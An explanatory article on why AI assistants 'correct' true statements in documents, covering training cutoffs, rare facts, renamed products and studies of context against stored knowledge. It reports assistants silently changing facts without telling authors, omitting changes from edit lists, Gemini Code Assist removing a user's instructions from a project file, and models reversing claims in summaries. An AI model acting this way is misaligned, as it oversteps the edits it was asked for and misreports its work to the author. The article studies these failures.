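# When an AI assistant "corrects" statements that are true

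## What is a wrong correction?

A wrong correction is a change, or a proposed change, that replaces a true statement in a document with a false one. Human editors have always made them, and AI assistants, the chat and writing programs built on large language models, now do too. People ask these programs to edit, summarise or check reports, news copy, encyclopedia articles and code files, and a model's training is sometimes less current or less detailed than the author's knowledge.

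In an invented example, a user pastes a report into an AI assistant in December 2026. The report includes the sentence "Helen Marsh, director of the national water agency, approved the plan on Tuesday." Marsh became director in November, but the assistant's model was trained on text that ends in June, in which the director is Tomas Brandt.

The assistant can do four things with the name. It can leave it alone. It can flag it, which means adding a visible note that the name may be wrong and leaving the text as written until the author decides. It can make a silent correction, which is a factual change made without telling the author, by putting in Brandt's name and handing the report back without mentioning it. Or it can look the appointment up first, find the agency's announcement, and then choose among the other three with better information. The options differ in how much time and effort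 they take and in how often they end badly. The assistant can also change the name and list the change among its edits, but the author will catch the change only by reading the list.

### The possible outcomes

| | The assistant changes the statement | The assistant leaves the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | Wrong correction (a false alarm) | The true statement survives |
| **The statement is false** | Right correction, if the replacement is true | Missed error |

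A wrong correction is a false alarm in this table, because the assistant reacts to an error that doesn't exist. A flag that proposes Brandt's name is also a wrong correction, but the report stays true unless the user accepts the proposal.

The "if" in the lower left cell allows for a fifth outcome, in which the assistant replaces one false statement with another. Suppose the draft had named a director who left in 2023, and the assistant replaced that name with Brandt's. The sentence is still false, but now it looks as if somebody has checked it. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of error correction in Chinese professional writing. The researchers ran three commercial proofreading products over 4 million characters of text and checked more than 16,000 of the suggestions by hand. They marked a suggestion "partially valid" when the product had found a real problem but proposed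 an unsuitable or incomplete fix. They later tested language models on paragraphs with planted errors. The best-scoring setup put about 66% of its edits in the right place, and about 63% also matched the reference fix. The difference is a rough measure of the fifth outcome, and probably a slight overestimate, since the scoring rejected valid fixes that differed from the reference.

*FactCorrector* (2026) describes a system that repairs factual errors in answers written by language models. In a claim-by-claim evaluation, the system corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims and failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The second figure is not a rate of wrong corrections, because it can include claims the system dropped as well as claims it made false. It does suggest that true statements are at real risk when a system tries to fix false ones.

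### Stored knowledge, cutoffs and retrieval

Brandt's name came from the model's stored knowledge (also called parametric knowledge), which is what a model learned in training and can state without looking anything up. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. After enough passages about Brandt, the weights make his name a likely continuation of "the director of the national water agency is". The model has no separate entry for the agency that gives a date and a source.

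Models recall some facts from their weights less reliably than others. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) cites findings that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer "B is A", and that a fact is reliably extractable only if the model saw it in diverse forms during training. A model is therefore unlikely to recall an appointment that one local newspaper covered once. The weights can also hold both old and new versions of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents models that can produce the newer fact but still give the outdated one by default.

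The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists June 2026 for its current line, so Marsh's appointment came about five months after that date. Older models with earlier cutoffs remain in use. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and warns that models may lack information about later events. The cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training text has only thin coverage of the last few months before the cutoff.

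A document can be more complete or accurate than a model's stored knowledge even when it contains no recent news. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) takes up an old distinction from the theory of belief revision, between learning more about a static world and updating because the world has changed. Marsh's appointment was a change in the world, and Brandt was the right answer in June. If the report instead gave the year a village built its first water tower, that fact would have been the same for decades, and the author would know something that the training text lacked or got wrong.

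Retrieval means looking up outside sources, such as web pages, while doing the task. The text of those pages goes into the model's input next to the report, so the model can use something that an agency published yesterday, and the user can open the same page and check it. Retrieval does not guarantee a right answer, because pages go out of date and contradict each other. In one case that Kai and colleagues describe, a search on a paragraph of government statistics returned two results that agreed with the paragraph's figure of 136 and one that gave 123. Stored knowledge would have given the system only one number, with nothing to compare it with. The system searched again, identified the outdated source and left the correct figure alone.

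### Counting right and wrong corrections

Suppose the user's report contains 200 factual statements and 4 of them are false. The base rate, which is the share of statements in a kind of text that are false before anyone checks them, is 2%. The assistant changes 8 statements. Three were false, and it corrects them. The other 5 were true, including the one about Marsh's directorship.

Precision is the share of a model's corrections or flags that are right, here 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of the real errors that the model finds, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The report had 4 false statements before the assistant corrected it and has 6 afterward, the 5 that the assistant introduced and the 1 that it missed.

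This assistant left 191 of the 196 true statements alone, so it is not especially reckless. If it checked a draft in which 40 of the 200 statements were false, and it corrected true and false statements at the same rates as before, it would fix 30 errors and wrongly change about 4 true statements, for a precision of roughly 88%. A precision figure therefore means little unless we also know what share of the statements in the text were false.

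Finished documents tend to look more like the clean report than the sloppy draft. Kai and colleagues confirmed an average of 4.06 errors per 10,000 characters for each product in professional text, mostly from government websites, and 13.62 in text from online forums. These figures are a loose guide to the base rate of false statements, because they combine wording and grammar errors with factual ones and include only what the products caught. When the researchers planted only factual errors in paragraphs, the same products corrected fewer than one in ten.

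### Neighbouring failures

If the assistant keeps Marsh's name but adds, without support, that she "previously ran the port authority", it has invented content, which researchers call hallucination. A wrong correction instead replaces something true that was already in the document. The replacement need not be invented, since Brandt exists and did run the agency.

The opposite failure, leaving a false claim uncorrected, is common. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first on their own and then inside a routine task whose instructions discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims on their own and 10.0% inside a task. Depending on the model, 19% to 90% of the claims it had corrected on their own went uncorrected inside a task. The same assistant could therefore leave a false date alone and change a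 correct name in the same paragraph. Making it more willing to object would presumably reduce missed errors but increase wrong corrections.

Over-correction is the wider term for changing text that had no error, whether for reasons of fact or style. Kai and colleagues saw models reword clean paragraphs and justify it with phrases like "more formal". Such style edits are usually only a nuisance and leave the truth of a statement unchanged, but they can also alter the content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars under various instructions. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, instructed to fix only the grammar, returned a version in which the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reversed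 the student's reason. The student's sentence is an opinion, so this edit does not meet the definition of a wrong correction, but the same change to a sentence about the results of a drug trial would.

Models also alter text because its content is sensitive. This is a failure of faithfulness, which means reporting or preserving what a source says, whether or not it is true. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 22 versions of language models to summarise pairs of documents that matched except for the central claim. One document made a claim the model would agree with, and the other made a conflicting claim. When simply asked for a summary, every model was less faithful to the conflicting document, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries reversed the claim without any indication. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to post-training, the later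 stage of training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. An altered summary of health misinformation may well be truer than its source. It misreports the source, but it is not a wrong correction. Zahraei and colleagues accepted a faithful summary with a separate, explicit disclaimer, which is similar to flagging a claim in an edited document.

### Proofreading, revising and "tidy this up"

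*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) uses "proofreading" for correcting language and "revising" for correcting facts. In one example, a sentence places the Tokyo Olympics "on 2020". Changing "on" to "in" is proofreading, and changing 2020 to 2021, the year the Games took place, is revising. If the sentence had correctly said 2021 and an assistant changed it to 2020 because the Games kept the name Tokyo 2020, that would be a wrong correction, though it would look much like a typo fix.

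They also split revising into detecting a doubtful passage and correcting it. A flag needs only the detecting.

The line between language and fact is not always sharp. The three authors, who did the work at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, concede in a footnote that proofreading might address factual errors too. They sorted the errors in 234 of Nikkei's published correction notices. In 23 cases, the writer had picked the wrong Japanese characters for the right sound, a typing slip that can cause a factual error, such as replacing a manager's surname with a different name that is pronounced the same. Many of the other errors came down to a single wrong word or number, so correcting a fact can take as small an edit as correcting a spelling.

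Professional editors deal with this by agreeing on the scope first. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading* excludes fact-checking from both substantive editing (work on structure and meaning) and copyediting. It treats checking names and dates as a separate job that should come before any editing. Proofreaders query problems and do not change content. By these rules, an editor with doubts about Marsh would raise a query. Everyday usage is much looser. The manual says that what many people call proofreading is copyediting, and Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* warns that people often stretch "copy editing" to cover fact checking.

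A user who types "tidy this up" has not said how much the assistant may change. The user may want only the commas fixed, or may be glad to have a wrong date corrected too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that an assistant asked to transform a text, such as by translating or reformatting it, should change nothing that the user did not ask to have changed. Its example is a request to add type labels to a short piece of code meant to find the smallest number in a list. The code probably contains a bug, because it starts from zero and so returns zero for any list of positive numbers. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels, leave the bug in place and point it out. When a developer wants only the code back, there is no place for a comment, so the assistant should leave the bug without mentioning it.

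The rule works once the assistant can tell what the user asked for, and "tidy this up" leaves it unclear whether the user wants facts corrected too. OpenAI gives a very similar example of a misunderstanding, in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. When a request is unclear, OpenAI recommends that the assistant make a safe guess, state its assumptions and, where appropriate, ask the user a question. It also recommends that the assistant look up doubtful facts or say that it is unsure of them. With the water agency's report, the assistant would fix the commas, keep Marsh's name, and either check the appointment or mention its doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

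## Why does a model disagree with a true statement?

The assistant that doubted Helen Marsh's name was trained on text that ended before her appointment. Old training text is the most familiar cause of wrong corrections, but there are others. A product may have changed its name, a fact may be too obscure for the model to recall, or a figure may follow a local definition that seldom appears in training text. In each case, the model favours a different name or number over the correct one the author typed.

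Most of the well-documented cases involve a chatbot answering a question rather than editing a document. The few that involve real documents or code come from users' complaints online. Nobody counted the edits that went well, so these cases show that the failure happens but not how often.

### Events after the cutoff

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3, 2026. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, *Wired* magazine asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions of the first three, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

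ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to things like sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity rejected the question's premise and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes both answers in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* and notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

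The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. The cutoff explains why the news was missing from its stored knowledge, but not why it answered without searching the web. When the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model in two days, and attributes the different answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

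A model that lacks information about an event could say so, but its training text can make a flat denial likely. Text from before September 2024 has many passages in which Maduro is president, and presumably many articles debunking rumours of coups and invasions, but none in which US troops hold him. A model trained on that text is therefore likely to deny that they do, perhaps more likely than to admit ignorance, because people seldom write such admissions down.

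The same kind of mistake has turned up in news copy. In *Can ChatGPT learn the election results?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone at a news organisation complains that ChatGPT, when proofreading, always "corrects" President Trump to a former president. Telling a customised version of ChatGPT who won the election made no difference. One reply gives the model's training cutoff as October 2023, a year before the election. Another suggests that the user's prompt asked for a check of spelling and facts at once. The user doesn't say whether ChatGPT changed the copy or only proposed the change, but either would be a wrong correction. The account comes from only one person, but it is very plausible.

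### Why real evidence can look fake

A model may reject a true statement even when shown evidence for it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* describes an example, drawn from posts by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. The model's training text ended in 2024, and he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. When he told it that the date was November 17, 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Once he turned on search, it accepted the date and apologised.

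Gemini 3 gave specific reasons for rejecting genuine pictures, which should worry anyone who relies on a model's explanations. This happened in a conversation, not an edit, but an assistant could just as easily give specific reasons for a wrong correction.

A model may still suspect that true information is fake when it can search. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before its answers. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the US Department of War, but it had written in its reasoning that the search results carried 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire". On a question about the vice president, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing it. It treated the current date in its instructions, February 12, 2026, as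 further support for this. According to the post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, so a model can use search results even when it doubts them.

One likely reason a model mistakes real news for fiction is the date. If its training text ends in 2024, every passage in it about 2026 is a forecast, a plan, a novel or a thought experiment. A 2026 date is then a good sign that the text is hypothetical, and the model keeps that association when 2026 arrives. Post-training may add to this, because developers put models through many invented scenarios. A commenter on the blog post suggests that training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, could also contribute. A model that has learned to distrust strange claims in web pages might also distrust those that are true. These explanations are guesses, and Google has not confirmed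 any of them.

A model can also go wrong by assuming that no time has passed since its cutoff. Suppose that directors of agencies like Marsh's stay for five years on average, so the chance of a change in any month is about 1 in 60, and that the author gets a director's name wrong 2% of the time. Six months after the cutoff, the chance that the agency has a new director is about 10%, roughly five times the chance that the author made a mistake, so an unfamiliar name is probably right. If the model assumes that only one month has passed, the two explanations are about equally likely. If it assumes that no time has passed, the only explanation left is an error by the author.

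Many products give the model today's date for this reason, but models do not always use it well. In January 2026, Futurism (2026) asked several of them whether 2027 was next year. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, answered that 2027 was two years away. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both began with "No" and then corrected themselves. Claude stated the correct date, January 15, 2026, immediately after its wrong answer. Gemini 3 answered correctly. These were single questions to chatbots, but an assistant checking a report containing the phrase "next year, 2027" would need to do the same calculation.

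### Names and versions that change

Software developers rename their products often, and a name that is a few weeks old can look like a typing error. In 2025, Luiz_Gabriel_dos_San, a user of Google's coding assistant Gemini Code Assist, reported in *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant* that it kept replacing "gemini-2.5-flash" and a "flash-lite" preview from June with an older preview from April. A documentation file in the project explained that the April model was older and that the user wanted the newer ones. Code Assist rewrote that file, removed the instructions and set every function in the project to use the April model.

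This is the clearest case of a real document losing correct information, and unusually, the file already contained an answer to the assistant's objection. The cause is uncertain. The user blamed built-in guidelines that supposedly named only the April model as fast and efficient, but admitted not knowing how Google instructs the assistant. Outdated training data would explain the behaviour equally well, because data from before June 2025 would have included the April name and neither of the newer ones. Someone replied on Google's forum that the April label had pointed to the latest stable model since June 19, so some replacements may not have affected the running program. The user answered that this did not explain why the assistant removed Flash Lite, which is a different model.

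A model can dispute a true statement without having any false fact about it in its weights. In June 2025, according to the user report *FALSE BUG*, a developer using the programming tool Cursor changed "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest" to "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". Cursor's automatic code reviewer, BugBot, flagged the line but did not change it. It called the new name invalid, saying that "Claude 4" did not exist and that the name broke Anthropic's naming conventions. The model did exist. The older name has the version number before "sonnet", and the newer one has it after. BugBot had apparently picked up a rule that fitted the older names and used it to reject a name that followed a new rule.

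Programming libraries cause similar trouble, because their maintainers retire old functions and introduce new ones. tianpan.co's *Your Model Thinks Your Stack Is Two Years Old* (2026) reports on a 2025 conference paper that tested seven code models on eight popular Python libraries. The models used outdated functions in 25–38% of plausible completions, and in 70–90% when the surrounding code already contained outdated patterns. These figures don't measure wrong corrections, because the models were writing new code, not correcting existing code. But when a model edits a file that a developer has only half updated, the many old calls would make it more likely to change the few new ones back.

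Access to search has not solved the problem. In September 2026, an editor informally tested three chatbots on recent products for Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* Claude named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest phones after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Gemini missed the newest Claude model. ChatGPT got both right. A five-question test is weak evidence of which chatbot is best, but it does show that recent chatbots with search can still give outdated answers.

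### When older text outnumbers newer text

A model's knowledge of a subject can end well before its developer's stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that matches a model's knowledge of a particular source, such as Wikipedia. In its tests, effective cutoffs often differed drastically from reported ones, particularly in newer models.

It traced the difference to two features of the training data. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically releases new collections of web pages. A collection dated 2023 holds whatever was on the web when the crawler visited, including pages that hadn't been updated for years and old copies of encyclopedia articles. Developers also try to delete duplicates, but two versions of an article that differ by a few sentences can both survive. A model may therefore be trained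 on many old versions of an article and only one current version. If the article names an agency's director, the model is trained on the old name many times.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs differently in *LLMLagBench*. They wrote or selected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand. They put the questions to each model, scored every answer from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find the dates when the average score dropped.

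| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Dates at which the score dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Grok-4's stated cutoff is accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's is accurate as an end point, but the model's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for events after February 2023, almost two years before that cutoff. Part of that fall may reflect caution rather than ignorance, because the share of questions the model declined to answer also rose, from 29% to 47%. GPT-OSS-120B is more worrying for an author because it declined only 32% of questions about events after September 2023 and answered most of the rest wrongly, with an average score of 0.19.

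A model's answer about its own cutoff is learned and can be wrong, like any other answer it gives, so asking for the cutoff is no substitute for measuring it. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of later events, although its knowledge may have extended a few months further.

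All of these models are now old, and newer ones have later cutoffs, but a model with a later cutoff can still favor an outdated fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tested four fairly small models on 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. The models gave the older name a higher probability than the newer one in just over half of the cases. In many of these, the model may never have learned the newer name, so the researchers kept only the changes for which a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. Among those, the model still favored the older name by default in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the model.

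Beginning the question with a date switched the answer to the newer name in 61–81% of these conflicts. The researchers then ran each model on a dated and an undated version of the same question and copied part of its internal state at a single layer from the dated run into the undated one. This alone changed the answer in 72–85% of cases. Both results indicate that the newer name was in the weights but the model favored the older one. The researchers tested only indirectly the obvious explanation, that the older name appeared more often in training.

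A reform in Vietnam shows the same problem in current models. On July 1, 2025, the country merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its districts and redrew almost all of its wards, which made thousands of addresses outdated. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on these changes and found at least 20 that could usually name a ward's new province when the question mentioned the reform. When the question only asked which province an old address was in, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. When the question began with a date after the reform, several of the models gave the new province alone 100% of the time. Without a date, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did better than most, giving the new province alone about half the time.

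Some of those old answers are defensible, because a question that names an abolished district can be read as a question about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards using current names that had existed before the reform. With these names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85–93% of cases, which suggests that the old wording had led to their earlier answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82% of the names. Presumably, the two Claude models would be fairly unlikely to wrongly "correct" an up-to-date Vietnamese address, but there is some risk that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would.

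Where the date appears also matters. With reasoning turned off and today's date in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers. Putting the date at the start of the question worked better. When reasoning was also turned on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

Knowing that something has changed can itself cause errors. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 moved some wards from provinces that had kept their names into neighbouring ones, and their accuracy on those wards fell by about 20 points. An assistant that has learned of a big reform might similarly "update" an address that was already correct. Models also know the main changes in the reform much better than the details. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer could name the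 new province for 68–84% of the affected wards, but the new ward for at most 4% of the renamed ones.

### Rare facts

A model can be wrong about the year a village built its water tower because hardly anyone has written about it. The training cutoff can't explain the error, since the year hasn't changed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises two influential studies from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in size brought roughly the same improvement. Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable on less popular facts and that retrieval succeeded where stored knowledge failed. Both results suggested that models forget, or never learn, facts that seldom appear in their training data.

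A model that lacks a rare fact often states something false instead. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked about obscure topics frequently do this fluently and without expressing uncertainty. The false statement is often true of something better known. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare subjects, notes that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones.

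*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) offers an explanation for this. Suppose the user's report also names the director of a small regional water agency. A sentence about that agency shares nearly all its words with sentences about the national one, except for the word or two that give the region. If the training text has a thousand passages about the national director and three about the regional one, the shared words make the national director's name likely, and the region's name does too little to offset them. According to the paper, the error rate rises with the logarithm of the popularity ratio (here, 1,000 to 3), so going from ten times as popular to a hundred times adds about as much error as going from a hundred to a thousand. A longer shared context also makes the effect stronger.

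When editing a report, the model would replace an obscure name with a well-known one. This error is hard for a human reader to catch because the well-known name looks right.

Research on recent models has changed the explanation, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 Wikipedia facts to separate those a model has not stored from those it has stored but cannot recall. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the answer, then either let it continue or asked it the question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two of them in the reverse direction, and required the model to get all four right most of the time.

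GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning, such models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. A page's popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% from the least-viewed. When the models reasoned first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

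A model checking a true statement in a document has the surrounding text, much as in the storage test, and it also has the right answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models which struggled to produce an answer in the reverse direction could usually pick it from a list. Tests that ask bare questions may therefore overstate how often a model would dispute a rare but true statement. The comparison is imperfect because a multiple-choice list always includes the right answer, and a document may not. Wikipedia is also an easy case because its facts are more prominent than those in a parish newsletter or a company's internal report, and a model may never have seen the internal report.

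A subject's popularity doesn't reliably predict which statements a model will get wrong either. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what three models could state about 600 subjects at three levels of popularity. DeepSeek V3.2 was more accurate about better-known subjects, which fits the older studies. GPT-5.4 produced more of the known facts about popular subjects, but the share of its statements that were right fell from 69% for the least popular subjects to 62% for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's results hardly changed with popularity.

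### Local figures and definitions

Official statistics combine several of these difficulties because they are obscure, numerous and change every year. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 100 questions about population and health statistics, each asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions were in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66–79% on the British and American figures in English. None of the eight scored above 31% on the Nigerian figures in any language.

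The design separates not knowing a figure from having trouble with the language. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered the models' scores on the Nigerian questions by an average of 9 points, while switching from questions about Britain or America to questions about Nigeria lowered their scores in English by about 30. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference. An author writing about Nigeria in perfect English would therefore still face most of the problem.

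The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because a single survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, which makes the questions far from independent, and another language model did the grading. But the gap is very large, and an extension to all 54 African countries found the same pattern. The best model scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture but only 26% on statistics. An assistant that knows a country's presidents well can still be very unreliable on its birth rate, so good performance on one part of a report is poor evidence about the rest.

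Other researchers have found similar gaps. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench and WorldBench. On LocalBench, the reported accuracy was 56.8% on narrative questions about US counties and under 15.5% on numerical ones, so the weakness with local numbers is not confined to poor countries. WorldBench asked about the same economic and social indicators in different countries, and *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that errors were much more common for poorer countries. The same paper describes a benchmark of notable events on which models did better for the United States than for France or Brazil. It suggests that the cause is the small share of training text from underrepresented regions, and cites an audit that put South American material below 0.2% on average.

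Laws also vary by place. *Place Matters* (2025) found that the rate of invented legal facts varied with the place a question concerned, and was relatively low for Los Angeles. The study did not establish why, but mentions the scarcity of training text about smaller jurisdictions as a possible reason. A model with plenty of text about one country's rules may apply them to another's. For example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's measured cutoff. Here the model was giving advice, but if it had been checking a safety manual for a European factory, it would have had two reasons to doubt the correct limit: the limit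 was adopted after the model's cutoff, and it differed from the American thresholds.

Sometimes the model's figure is also correct, but under another definition. Afolabi and colleagues note that surveys give different figures for the same national statistic, so they tied each statistic in their 54-country set to a single source. Writers rarely have that protection. Suppose the water agency's report gives leakage as 14% of supply, counting only water that escapes from pipes, while an international database gives 22% because it also counts water that customers use without paying. The assistant replaces 14 with 22. The new number comes from a respectable source, but the sentence now makes a false claim about leaking pipes. Differences in units and accounting years cause the same problem. A company whose financial year ends in June can truthfully report annual sales that match no calendar-year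 figure on the web.

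## How does a disagreement become a silent change in the text?

An assistant asked to rewrite a passage usually produces the whole passage again, instead of changing only a word and leaving the rest alone, as a person editing on paper would. Even a true statement that needed no change stays in the text only if the model copies it correctly.

### Choosing the next word

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word from the user's instructions, the draft, and what it has written of the new version so far. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between two sources of information in this calculation, the weights learned in training and the contents of the prompt. The two usually favour the same word, but they favour different words for Marsh's name.

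Suppose the user asked for a smoother version of the report, and the model has written "The plan won approval on Tuesday from the director of the national water agency,". The director's name comes next. The user's draft makes "Helen" more likely, but the model's training makes "Tomas", the old name, more likely after that phrase. By reordering the sentence, the model has raised the chance that it writes "Tomas".

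Many parts of the network add to the score of each candidate word, and an exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. Each point of difference between two words multiplies their relative likelihood by about 2.7, so a word with a 3-point lead is about 20 times as likely as the other. If copying from the draft gives "Helen" 6 points and stored knowledge gives "Tomas" 3, then "Helen" has a probability of about 95%, ignoring all other words. If Brandt was much more prominent in the training text and "Tomas" gets 5 points, the probability of "Helen" falls to 73%. If "Tomas" gets 7 points, it becomes more likely than "Helen".

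Once the model has written "Tomas", "Brandt" is almost certain to follow. The new sentence then becomes part of the input for the next one, so a later "she" may turn into "he". The report stays consistent, which makes the error harder to notice. Each further rewrite could introduce another error.

This process doesn't require the model to record that it has changed a fact. If the user asks for a list of edits, the model generates that list word by word too, and may omit the name.

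A disagreement can also change the text more deliberately. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning includes "the director is Tomas Brandt, so this must be a mistake", that sentence becomes part of the input and makes Brandt's name more likely in the new version. The model might not tell the user about the change.

Researchers can partly observe the competition between the two names inside a network. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital, and estimated which city the model favoured after each layer. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Earlier researchers had identified components that mostly copy from the prompt and others that mostly recall stored facts, which suggests switching off the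 second kind as a fix. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such components swapped roles when the conflict changed slightly.

A model may change a text even when told to copy it exactly. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' tests, models had to repeat sentences word for word, including small mistakes such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually did so, but larger ones more often wrote the corrected word, presumably because they had learned more strongly what normal sentences look like. The problem has since eased. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the test on newer models, and all of them did better when they reasoned for longer.

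### Setting a document against stored knowledge

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about topics such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each model answered once from stored knowledge and again with a relevant document that contained either the right answer or an altered one.

The models' main weakness was accepting false answers from documents. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, it gave the document's answer 61% of the time. The opposite case, where only the document was right, is closer to a wrong correction. In that case, the six models kept their own wrong answer 4–7% of the time, gave the document's answer 79–90% of the time, and otherwise gave a third answer.

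Wu and colleagues also measured what made a model ignore the document. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the probability the model gave its own answer, its chance of using the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Models also used the document less often when its value was surprising. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from stored knowledge. It accepted the correct 30 mg from a document, and also a false 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg. Ignoring the 300 mg figure was sensible, but the model would also tend to ignore an author's figure that was very surprising but true.

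These models are now old, but newer ones also usually follow a document when nothing else in the conversation bears on the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked about the film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When these two models answered the question before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. So if a user asks an assistant who runs the water agency and then pastes the report into the same conversation, the assistant may be more likely to replace Marsh's name.

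After answering a question themselves, the models were more likely to keep their answer if the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its own answer for 85% of the least popular subjects but only 54% of the most popular. The instructions also mattered. The models followed the document nearly 100% of the time when told to use only the document, and 6–71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Asking a model to "check the facts in this report" is rather like telling it to use its own knowledge.

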